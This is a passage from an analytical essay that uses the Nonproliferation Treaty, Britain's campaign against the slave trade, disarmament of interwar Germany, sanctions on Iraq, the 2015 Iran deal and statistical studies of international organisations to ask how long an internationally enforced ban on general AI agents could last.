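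In Gibbons's view, the treaty's greatest success is a strong norm against acquiring the bomb. The governments that have pursued the bomb in recent decades, such as those of North Korea and Syria, also break other international rules. The norm helped President Barack Obama win wide support for sanctions on Iran, because other governments agreed that Iran's conduct was wrong. But it is hard to separate a norm's effect from the power of the states that defend it, and the most powerful state was organising these sanctions.

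Fairness seems to have mattered surprisingly little to whether governments joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. Gibbons found few signs that they joined because the nuclear powers promised to disarm, and many joined despite thinking the treaty unjust. Yet she recommends faster disarmament. When Miller asks why fairness should matter more in future, Gibbons answers that frustration has been growing since the Cold War, while the United States is losing the means to overcome it. If she is right, a dominant enforcer could keep an unequal AI ban going for years without seeing how much resentment it had caused, and that resentment would do the most damage once the enforcer's power had declined.

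These explanations are compatible, and their effects are hard to tell apart because American power, shared interests and the norm all grew stronger in the 1990s. Only a long American decline could show how much the regime needed American power, and such a decline may have begun recently.

### More great powers and fewer agreements

Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable Institution Under Fire?*, identify four features that have kept the nonproliferation regime effective: wide membership, the ability to adapt, enforcement and fairness. They argue that the dominance of two superpowers, and then of one, largely supported these features, while a world of several great powers may undermine them. In such a world, more governments have to agree before anything changes, and each has its own allies and customers to protect.

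Signs of this appeared before relations with Russia broke down over Ukraine in 2014. In 2012, Gibbons notes, Russia challenged IAEA plans to make inspections more efficient, although it had previously supported the plans and they would not have applied to Russia. The United States and its allies usually require countries that buy nuclear technology from them to accept the Additional Protocol. Egypt refused it and still arranged help from Russia and China with a planned reactor. As in the Cold War, a reluctant country could turn to another great power.

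A further setback came on February 5, 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired. A former EU ambassador to the IAEA notes in an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences that this left both arsenals without binding treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. The two countries own about 90 per cent of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. China has expanded its arsenal from around 200 warheads in 2019 to about 600, by American estimates, and has declined to join talks on reductions.

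On May 22, 2026, the NPT's members ended their five-yearly review conference without an agreed document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, the war in Ukraine in 2022, and a sentence about Iran in 2026. But the 2026 negotiators had already weakened or removed passages on a successor to New START, on never using nuclear weapons first, and on ending the production of material for bombs. The next review conference is due in 2031.

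The treaty's older achievements have lasted better. All but a handful of states are members, and inspectors still work in most of them. In Krasner's terms, there may be a long lag between the shift in power and the collapse of the rules, if they collapse at all. New commitments seem to need more active leadership than old ones. An AI ban could not rely on old commitments for as long, because its members would have to keep lowering the computing limit as algorithms improved.

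How long nuclear treaties lasted also varied with whom they restrained. The NPT, which mainly limits countries without nuclear weapons, is still in force. The two strongest nuclear powers limited themselves through New START and earlier treaties on medium-range missiles and missile defences, all of which have ended. An AI ban would have to restrain the leading AI powers as well as the countries behind them.

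The former ambassador expects the NPT to survive in form but wonders whether it will become mainly ceremonial. Two reasons for restraint have weakened. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for security assurances, which did not protect it from Russia. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites showed that accepting inspections does not protect a country from being bombed. Governments may conclude that the treaty imposes obligations on them without making them safer.

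Even so, North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. It acquired nuclear technology that it said was for peaceful purposes, left the treaty and used the technology for weapons. This comes close to waiting out an enforcer, although North Korea exploited the rules more than any decline in the enforcer's power. Gibbons can imagine other countries leaving in protest at the nuclear powers while still promising their neighbours not to build bombs, so the restraint would continue outside the treaty.

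### Counting uranium and copying software

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are difficult to make, and inspectors can measure them and compare the amounts with a government's records. Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, so no design can work with only a few grams of uranium.

Inspectors could count AI chips too, although developers will need fewer of them as algorithms improve. A finished model is also easy to copy. After Khan stole enrichment secrets, Pakistan still had to build centrifuges and spend years enriching uranium. A thief who copied a general agent could use it as soon as he had enough chips to run it.

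Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Governments controlled early nuclear research, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it throughout the economy. Entering the AI field takes fewer people and resources, and states have more difficulty checking what others are building. A country could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but doing without general agents might mean losing a great deal of income.

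The advantages of more nuclear weapons also level off. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little to its safety, which is one reason Britain and France could accept much smaller arsenals than the superpowers. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, so a state slightly behind might never feel secure enough to stop developing it.

The planners of 1946 hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs, so that countries could have nuclear power without a route to weapons. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this would not work reliably. An AI ban relies just as heavily on a technical boundary, the one between narrow tools and general agents. If engineers could easily turn permitted tools into general agents, inspectors would have to watch every advanced user of legal AI.

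### Enforcers that keep the weapon

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets its strongest enforcers keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. This is unfair, but it gives those enforcers a reason to uphold the treaty, because each new nuclear state would reduce their advantage. They could also use their weapons to protect allies that agreed not to build any. An AI enforcer that obeyed its own ban would have no general AI agent to protect allies with, so it would have to offer narrow defensive tools instead. To keep enforcing the ban, it would also need to fear the technology itself, since it would be giving up the most valuable kind of AI.

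A ban that bound everyone would give weaker states less reason to complain that the world is divided into haves and have-nots. They might still resent the enforcer's superior tools. Sharing those tools could ease some of that resentment, but it would also reduce the enforcer's lead.

An early AI ban could avoid part of the dispute over the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States already had bombs, so it and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether disarmament or inspection should come first. If governments banned general agents before anyone had built one, no state would have to give up a finished weapon. Governments would still have to decide whether the enforcer should open its own laboratories to inspectors before or after it inspected everyone else's.

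## Bans imposed by a stronger power: the slave trade, Germany, Iraq and Iran

The superpowers negotiated the Nonproliferation Treaty with each other and then recruited everyone else. Other countries would have much less say in an AI ban that one state enforced with its own tools. Four earlier bans began more like such an AI ban than like the treaty. Britain set out to end the Atlantic slave trade in 1807, the victors of the First World War disarmed Germany, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its most dangerous weapons in 1991, and a group of powers used sanctions to make Iran accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

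### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

When Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves, it gave up a business that Britain dominated. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies, which relied on slave labour, produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. The British expected other countries to follow quickly. Most did not, and Britain spent the next sixty years persuading, bribing and forcing them to stop.

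Britain's main advantage was the Royal Navy, which kept squadrons off West Africa and South America and in the Caribbean. Around 1850, the height of the campaign, anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In all, the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Yet slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Even if the navy freed all 150,000 in those forty years, it freed only one person for every fourteen shipped. A slaver deterred only by a 25 per cent risk, like the state in the earlier worked example, would have kept sailing.

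Slavers could also easily evade the patrols by sailing under another country's flag, because British officers needed a foreign government's permission to search its ships in peacetime. Britain therefore negotiated treaties that let it search other countries' ships, often in return for the same right over its own. International courts in Freetown, Havana and Rio de Janeiro, which Martinez describes in *Slave Trade on Trial*, enforced these treaties. They could confiscate a ship but not imprison its crew.

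The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag. Many Americans and French people suspected that Britain's real aim was to control the seas. France had agreed to mutual searches of ships in 1831, but they angered the French public so much that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. Other governments could also suspect an AI enforcer of ulterior motives, since tools that find banned projects would also uncover legal commercial and military secrets.

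The trade ended when the countries that bought slaves stopped letting them in. France freed its slaves in 1848. Brazil outlawed imports in 1831 under British pressure but hardly enforced the ban until 1850, when British warships entered its ports and it passed a new law. Cuba, a Spanish colony, followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. Marginal Revolution describes the patrols as a modest success at best and gives more weight to Brazil's law. These judgements are compatible, because Britain got better results from coercing governments than from chasing ships, though it could coerce only the weaker governments. France and the United States stopped importing slaves when they chose to. If either the United States or China enforced an AI ban, the other would similarly be able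 to decide for itself whether to comply.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade lost Britain about 5,000 lives, and 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Ships, diplomats and courts accounted for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, as other countries took over the business Britain had given up. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. An AI enforcer that obeyed its own ban might also spend little on policing compared with the income it gave up.

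Britain kept paying for its campaign against the slave trade for so long largely because of its domestic politics. Most of the committed abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Many of them feared that God would punish the whole nation for tolerating slavery. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of voters and often held the balance between the main parties. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that costly moral campaigns abroad are most likely when they are part of a programme of reform at home. Fear of general agents could sustain a similar movement, since its members would also fear for their own country.

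The slave trade ended while Britain still had the world's strongest navy, so slavers never outlasted its naval lead. By the time other fleets caught up in the twentieth century, the United States, Cuba and Brazil had abolished slavery itself, and a slave ship would have had no legal market to supply. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s and treaties spanning Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and Africa. The international slave trade remains close to zero today.

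Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, places slavery among several activities, including piracy, counterfeiting and aircraft hijacking, that nearly all states came to forbid in their own criminal law as well as in treaties. Once that happens, each country's police and courts do most of the enforcing, and the ban no longer depends on one navy. Nadelmann also argues that such prohibitions work badly against activities, such as drug trafficking, that need few resources and little expertise, are easy to hide, and satisfy strong demand. Slave ships and plantations were hard to hide, as huge data centres are now. If general agents became cheap enough to build in an ordinary office, an AI ban would start to face the same enforcement problems as the ban on drugs.

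### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, poison gas and any military air force. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, and Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany at any time. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections by the Allied control commission, all at German expense.

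Threats worked while the Allies agreed. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and the Germans visibly sped up disarmament. By the spring of 1922 the Germans had destroyed nearly six million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

But Germany had also begun to evade the treaty. From 1920 General Hans von Seeckt secretly planned rearmament and trained a military elite that could lead a much larger army. German officers and companies worked on tanks, aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not follow them. Submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The army hid the extent of its Soviet work even from German politicians. Shipbuilders also took advantage of what the treaty allowed. It capped the weight of armoured ships but not the size of their guns, and the Allies had no control over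 German military spending, so engineers designed fast, heavily armed "pocket battleships". A country under an AI ban could use both methods, moving forbidden research to a state outside the ban and having its best engineers work on permitted tools at home.

Tanner writes that the German government also slowed disarmament deliberately, expecting the Allies to soften the terms eventually. This was reasonable, because the Allies disagreed about the purpose of the terms. France wanted to keep Germany weak indefinitely, while Britain wanted to bring it back as an equal. The United States never joined the inspections, because the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, and German passive resistance stopped most inspections for almost two years. Later that year the Allies gave each country a veto over the commission's work,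 which slowed it further.

When inspections resumed, the Allies found that Germany had met about 95 per cent of the terms. By then they had other priorities. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925, and the Allies did not want to push it closer to Moscow. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union, but the Allies took no action. The commission left on January 31, 1927, according to a note in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* records. Time's *Momentous Transition* (1927) reported that Marshal Ferdinand Foch had announced full German compliance although he knew this was untrue.

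The Allies could still have enforced the treaty. Tanner judges that even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer soldiers than the French active army, and no heavy weapons. But the Allies had lost the will to act, and the last of their troops left the Rhineland in 1930. In March 1935 Hitler openly reintroduced conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed, and in 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland unopposed.

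Enforcing the old limits on Germany came to require a major war only as rearmament sped up in the later 1930s. The enforcers therefore lost the will to act first, and this led them to lose the ability. An observer who compared only the two sides' armies in 1927 would have thought the ban secure. An enforcer of AI restrictions could make the same mistake if it measured its technical lead carefully but didn't check whether its allies and voters still supported enforcement.

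The treaty had presented German disarmament as the first step towards limits on every country's weapons. Those limits never came, and Tanner blames this more than the coercion for the failure to build a stable peace. The inspections also humiliated many Germans. Wilhelm Groener, a general and former defence minister, argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups such as the Nazis. General disarmament probably would not have satisfied Hitler, but equal limits would have given earlier German governments less reason to evade the treaty and the British less reason to sympathise with German complaints.

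### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors worked inside the country, coalition aircraft patrolled parts of its airspace, and sanctions prevented Saddam Hussein's government from selling oil freely.

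After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group interviewed captured officials about Saddam's intentions. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the group's report, reports that he at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years. His officials declared some weapons and hid others. In July 1991, after unexpectedly thorough inspections, he had many of the hidden weapons secretly destroyed. Iraq kept no adequate record of this, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

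In August 1995 Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then had to admit that its biological programme had been larger than it had declared. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that new admissions and continued denial both made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions. The government also had trouble controlling its own officials. A country that had hidden a forbidden AI project and later abandoned it could face the same dilemma, unless the restriction regime offered some form of amnesty.

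The sanctions weakened while the coalition still had military superiority. From late 1996 a UN programme allowed Iraq to sell oil to buy food and medicine, which rescued its economy. Iraq also earned about $11 billion outside UN control between the early 1990s and 2003, mostly from trade deals with other governments. It courted Russia, France and China, which could influence the Security Council's decisions. Inspectors left in 1998, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

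The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions first and then rebuild his weapons, mainly to counter Iran. He would have focused on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and moved towards a nuclear capability more gradually. If this is right, Iraq is the clearest known case of a government that mostly complied with a ban while waiting for enforcement to end.

Some of the evidence that Saddam intended to rearm is direct. Abd Hamid Mahmud, his secretary, said Saddam had told him privately that Iraq would reacquire such weapons after sanctions. Two scientists recalled Husayn Kamil telling weapons scientists in a 1993 speech that their programmes would resume and expand once the inspectors left. Saddam had also ordered officials to keep nuclear scientists employed and in the country. The investigators found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, far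 above the legal limit.

Other testimony is weaker or points the other way. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, and Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, a senior science adviser, both expected Saddam to restart the programmes. But Aziz said Saddam had never formally stated this intention, and Ja'far had never heard him say so explicitly. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, wrote that Saddam had told officials Iraq did not intend to return to its old programmes if the Security Council kept its side of the bargain, which Huwaysh took to include the Council's stated goal of a Middle East free of such weapons. In another interview, Huwaysh guessed that Iraq would have revived many of the programmes within five years.

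The investigators found no written plan and no staff assigned to make one. This does not prove much, because Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told American senators that the regime avoided written records, according to PBS (2004). The witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution, so they had reasons to shift blame or please their captors. When an interrogator asked Saddam, he only implied that Iraq would have done what was necessary. *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), a post on the blog emptywheel, criticises how the interrogator drew out this answer.

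There is strong evidence that Saddam put ending sanctions first and wanted to keep the option of rebuilding his weapons programs. The evidence is much weaker on which weapons he would have built and when, and the invasion made it impossible to find out.

Waiting also damaged Iraq's ability to break out. The Iraq Survey Group found that nuclear expertise decayed after 1991 and that nobody made a concerted effort to restart the programme. Iraq had abandoned its biological programme by 1996. It could probably have produced mustard gas in quantity within three to six months, but a nerve agent might have taken two years. The earlier worked example assumes that a state can break out as easily after ten years of waiting as on the first day, which Iraq could not have done. But under an AI ban, engineers could stay in practice by building legal narrow tools, so waiting might weaken a government's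 ability to break out much less.

### Iran since 2015

In 2015 Iran reached a deal on its nuclear programme with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. These countries could offer relief from sanctions that had badly damaged Iran's economy, and American air power remained an implicit threat. Unlike interwar Germany or Saddam's Iraq, Iran had a published timetable for when most of its restrictions would end.

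Iran agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. It also agreed, for fifteen years, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium supplies for twenty-five. Iran's promise not to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

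Critics said the timetable gave Iran a reason to wait. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that a decade was a very short time in the life of a nation. He argued that Iran could come close to a bomb by keeping the deal, because once the limits expired it could build a large enrichment industry, free of sanctions and with a stronger economy. President Obama conceded part of this in an NPR interview that April. He said that after about thirteen years Iran might have such good centrifuges that its breakout time would shrink almost to zero.

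Supporters replied that the deal gave the world time and inspections it would not otherwise have had. It lengthened the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran also got rid of nearly all its enriched uranium. If the other countries had insisted on permanent limits, they might have got none, which fits Fearon's argument that temporary agreements are easier to reach. After fifteen years, they would know far more about Iran's programme than they had at the start, and could still impose sanctions or use force.

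Neither side got to test its prediction, because President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions. Among other objections, he called the expiry dates unacceptable. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, and it stayed within them for about another year before it began to exceed them openly. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Under the original timetable, the limit on centrifuges would have lasted until January 2026 and the limits on enrichment until 2031. Trump withdrew partly to stop Iran from waiting out the limits, but the withdrawal gave Iran a reason to exceed them years before they were due to expire.

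Iran expanded enrichment after losing most of the economic benefits that the deal had promised, so its rapid progress is poor evidence of what it would have done in 2031 if it had kept them. A supporter of the withdrawal could argue otherwise, and the archive of Iran's earlier weapons research that Israel seized in 2018 does suggest that Iran wanted to preserve the knowledge.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and American aircraft bombed three of them on June 22. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any remaining party could bring back UN sanctions until October 18, 2025, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany offered to wait if Iran restored inspections and resumed talks. They began the process of restoring sanctions on August 28, and the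 sanctions returned a month later.

The Europeans had other reasons to act, but the deadline kept them from delaying the decision for long. An end date can therefore make enforcers act sooner, as well as make restricted states wait. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions, which left Iran with two large trading partners that might help it avoid them.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, and calls to leave the Nonproliferation Treaty grew. On September 20 an Iranian member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, filed an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that after two attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. The Egyptian newspaper Veto's *Iranian Parliamentary Proposal to Withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) also quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee. He said that Iran would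 not leave because higher officials had instructed against it, and that it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that even discussing withdrawal in parliament could have new harmful consequences.

Ardestani's position is, in effect, that Iran should stay in the treaty while leaving would be dangerous and leave once the weapon can protect the country. This was his own opinion, and it does not show that Iran's leaders had such a plan.

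In mid-November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal from the NPT a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026) reported that on November 23 Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided to leave. The bills were already registered, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. At that point the leadership had not decided to leave, so Iran was still a member of the treaty.

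### Shared aims, equal limits and end dates

| Ban | Did the restricted states come to share its aim? | Did the limits apply to everyone? | Could they see an end date? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | Yes, over several decades | Yes, Britain stopped first | No | The trade ended by 1867 and has stayed close to zero |
| German rearmament | No | No | Not for the limits, though the occupation was temporary | Open rearmament in 1935 |
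| Iraqi weapons | Probably not under Saddam | No, Iraq faced special rules | No date, but sanctions would end once Iraq had satisfied the Security Council | Invasion in 2003 |
| Iranian enrichment | Iran promised not to build weapons but did not accept permanent limits on enrichment | No | Yes, for most limits | American withdrawal in 2018, expansion, then air strikes |

The ban on the slave trade is the only one of the four that clearly outlasted its enforcer's dominance. It was also the only one that applied equally to the enforcer, and the only one whose purpose the restricted countries widely came to share. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each of these two features mattered. The first may have helped bring about the second, because Britain could hardly have persuaded others that the slave trade was wrong while its own ships carried slaves. An enforcer of AI restrictions that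 built general agents for itself would have the same difficulty persuading others.

A government can decide to wait for a restriction to end even if no end date is published. Saddam guessed that sanctions would last three years at most, but they lasted many years longer. German officials expected the Allies to tire and were largely right. Leaving the end date out of a treaty might therefore make waiting riskier, but it would not prevent it.

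The bans on Germany, Iraq and Iran also weakened while the enforcers still had much stronger forces. Germany had not matched the Allied armies by 1927, and neither Iraq in 1999 nor Iran in 2018 had caught up with the United States. The bans weakened because the enforcers disagreed with each other, wanted trade or new allies, or changed governments. The United States could still attack Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 after sanctions and inspections had faltered, but an enforcer of AI restrictions whose tools had fallen behind might not have that option.

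### How these cases could mislead

Bans often become famous because they led to war or cost a great deal. Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive moral effort by any state they knew of, so it is a poor guide to how long enforcers usually persist. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* is more sceptical about what force achieved in that campaign, and its argument that liberals should use force sparingly is a useful check on heroic accounts of it.

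Some less prominent cases from after the Second World War suggest that imposed limits can last. Finland and Austria, both covered in Tanner's collection, accepted restrictions on their armed forces and kept some of them until around the end of the Cold War. West Germany accepted controls on its weapons in 1954 as part of joining a Western alliance, and these lasted until 1986. Japan renounced military force in its own constitution, so its peace treaty needed no arms limits. Several of these arrangements lasted for more than thirty years, although Tanner argues that coercion prevents imposed limits from becoming lasting agreements.

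These cases are mixed evidence, however. Italy escaped most of its limits within a few years because the Western powers wanted it as an armed ally against the Soviet Union. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria broke theirs with Soviet encouragement as Moscow prepared for a possible war with Yugoslavia. Finland reinterpreted its treaty so that it could buy some forbidden aircraft and missiles. The restrictions on all these countries depended heavily on what the great powers wanted from them.

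Evidence about intentions is also uneven. Investigators could question Saddam's ministers because his government had fallen, and historians could read German records after 1945. A government that planned to wait out a ban and later changed its mind would leave few traces, because it would look like one that had always meant to comply. The known cases of waiting therefore probably overrepresent governments that kept to their plans.

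These cases differ from an AI ban most in the strength of the restricted states. Germany was a defeated great power, and Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the United States. None of the three could have retaliated by destroying its enforcers' cities. Among the countries Britain pressed to give up the slave trade, France and the United States were closest to it in power, and Britain never managed to force either.

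## Statistical studies: how long institutions and treaties last

Four bans are too few to show how long such arrangements usually last. Political scientists have collected much larger samples, mostly of international organisations, which are easier to count than treaties because they have offices and staff. Under the usual definition, an international organisation must have at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and a full meeting at least once every ten years.

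Large samples help correct *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and the Universal Postal Union from 1874. Organisations that ended early are mostly forgotten, and anyone who looked only at these two would conclude that international organisations easily last a century.

### How many organisations die

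The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) takes this figure as its starting point. The defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average. About half of them ended within twenty years of founding, so roughly one in five of all 561 did not reach its twentieth year.

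Cooperation did not always end when an organisation did. Nearly half of the organisations that ended merged into another body or gave way to a successor, as GATT did to the WTO. Another 48 stopped operating without being formally dissolved. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

International organisations died at higher rates around the world wars and again after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, likewise finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. Organisations with many members survived better. Of the 47 that existed just before the First World War, 31 were still working a decade after the peace settlement, and these had on average twice as many members as the rest. But successful organisations also attract members, so large membership may partly be a result of survival.

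The kind of work an organisation does also matters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) estimate in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that a security organisation is about 75 per cent more likely to die in a given year than an economic one, though this figure is uncertain. They estimate that a technical or scientific organisation is about half as likely to die as an economic one. An AI inspectorate would do technical work for a security purpose, so it is unclear which figure applies.

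### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation can survive without achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. Gray estimated how much each group of countries would trade given their wealth, distance, languages and colonial history. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least that much. If it still operated but its members traded less, Gray called it a zombie. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

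The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body founded in the late 1980s, shows how long an organisation can exist without functioning. Its leaders stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and the group did not meet in full again until after the Arab Spring. Many datasets would record it as functioning throughout.

Gray found that organisations did better when their secretariats could act independently of governments and when their headquarters were in cities where officials wanted to live. In one version of the analysis, but not the others, more ambitious agreements were more likely to end.

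Trade is an imperfect measure, because countries may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation. Still, it is useful to ask, as Gray does, whether members behave differently from how they would have behaved anyway, which is close to what Downs and colleagues meant by depth. For an AI ban, this would mean estimating how much computing power each country would devote to general agents without the ban, and comparing that with what inspectors found. Meetings would be much easier to count, and in a brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes tracking an organisation's meetings and activities against its own past record. That could reveal that an inspectorate is in decline, but not that a country is running a secret project while attending every meeting.

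### Which designs survive

Debre and Dijkstra looked for features that predict survival. They drew a random sample of 150 organisations, balanced by region and subject, and made sure it included prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. Between 1815 and 2014, 36 of the 150 died, 16 gave way to successors and 9 merged into other bodies. The median organisation lasted about 65 years, and the risk was highest in the first two or three decades. Tegmark's couple of decades would therefore fall within that period.

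They used survival analysis, which compares the organisations that ended in each year with those that survived it. Organisations still running in 2014 count for the years they had completed by then, so there is no need to guess when they will end.

The clearest predictor of survival was the size of the secretariat. Organisations with more than 50 staff had about a quarter of the risk of death of smaller ones, and about a tenth since 1945. Staff can broker compromises and find new supporters. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to give more and kept working.

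Debre and Dijkstra also tested whether the distribution of power among members affected survival, and found no effect. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing hegemonic stability theory, and the result favours Keohane. But the evidence is weak, because with only 36 deaths the analysis could easily miss a real effect. The measure of power also combines military spending and personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, and population, none of which would show whether an enforcer's detection tools had fallen behind.

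The result on staff also has problems. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that powerful states may give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep. Exact staff numbers were also missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. If the historical literature gave no sign of a large staff, they recorded a small one. Some failed organisations may therefore appear to have had small staffs only because they left few records.

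Only four of the large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Soviet bloc's economic council, a body for information technology that lost out to UNESCO, and the Rhineland Commission, which oversaw the Allied occupation of western Germany after the First World War. Debre and Dijkstra attribute the commission's death to German rearmament, but the Allies had left the Rhineland before Germany rearmed openly. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and finds that major organisations die at a considerably lower rate than minor ones.

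### Fixed terms and escape clauses

Governments often sign agreements without knowing how much they will gain or lose. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that flexible terms can make them more willing to sign and less likely to break the agreement. A fixed duration gives a dissatisfied government a date on which it can leave or ask for better terms. A renegotiation clause lets members revise the rules as they learn more, and an escape clause lets a member set aside an obligation in difficult times.

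An AI ban would involve much of this uncertainty, since nobody knows how quickly algorithms will improve or how dangerous general agents will be. At scheduled reviews, members could lower the computing limit and adjust each country's benefits. The reviews could also give a state that was catching up a reason to stay and bargain instead of breaking out. An escape clause would be much riskier, because a state might need to suspend the ban only once to finish a general agent.

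Debre and Dijkstra checked founding treaties for withdrawal clauses, amendment or expiry clauses, and vague mandates that leave room to adapt. None of these had a clear effect on whether an organisation died or was replaced. This does not refute Koremenos's claim that flexible agreements are less likely to be broken, because Debre and Dijkstra measured whether organisations still existed. Governments may also insist on flexible terms when they already expect trouble. Flexible agreements would then face harder conditions from the start, and might last no longer than rigid ones even if flexibility helped.

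In roughly their first decade, organisations that decided by majority vote were more likely to die than those that required consensus, but afterwards they were less likely to. Majority voting would make it easier to lower a computing limit over one country's objection, but it might also drive that country out while the organisation was still new.

### Who leaves and who follows

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the most complete figures on exit. The researchers searched news reports and archives and found 488 departures from 534 organisations since 1914. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen recently. About half of the states that withdrew later returned.

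By one estimate, governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave an institution. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and over 50 actual exits. These two counts are hard to compare because a state may leave without first threatening to, but governments may carry out threats to leave regional organisations more often than the one-in-ten estimate implies.

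States are more likely to withdraw when their views have moved away from those of other members and when their power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the second pattern to bargaining. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it threatens to leave while it still has leverage. A rising state has reason to wait, because it will be able to demand better terms later.

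This supports the earlier worry that the enforcer of an AI ban might leave before anyone else does. It also suggests that a rising state may stay in the ban because it hopes to rewrite the rules, without planning to build a general agent. This is a milder kind of waiting than the one in the worked example, and the enforcer would find it hard to tell the two apart.

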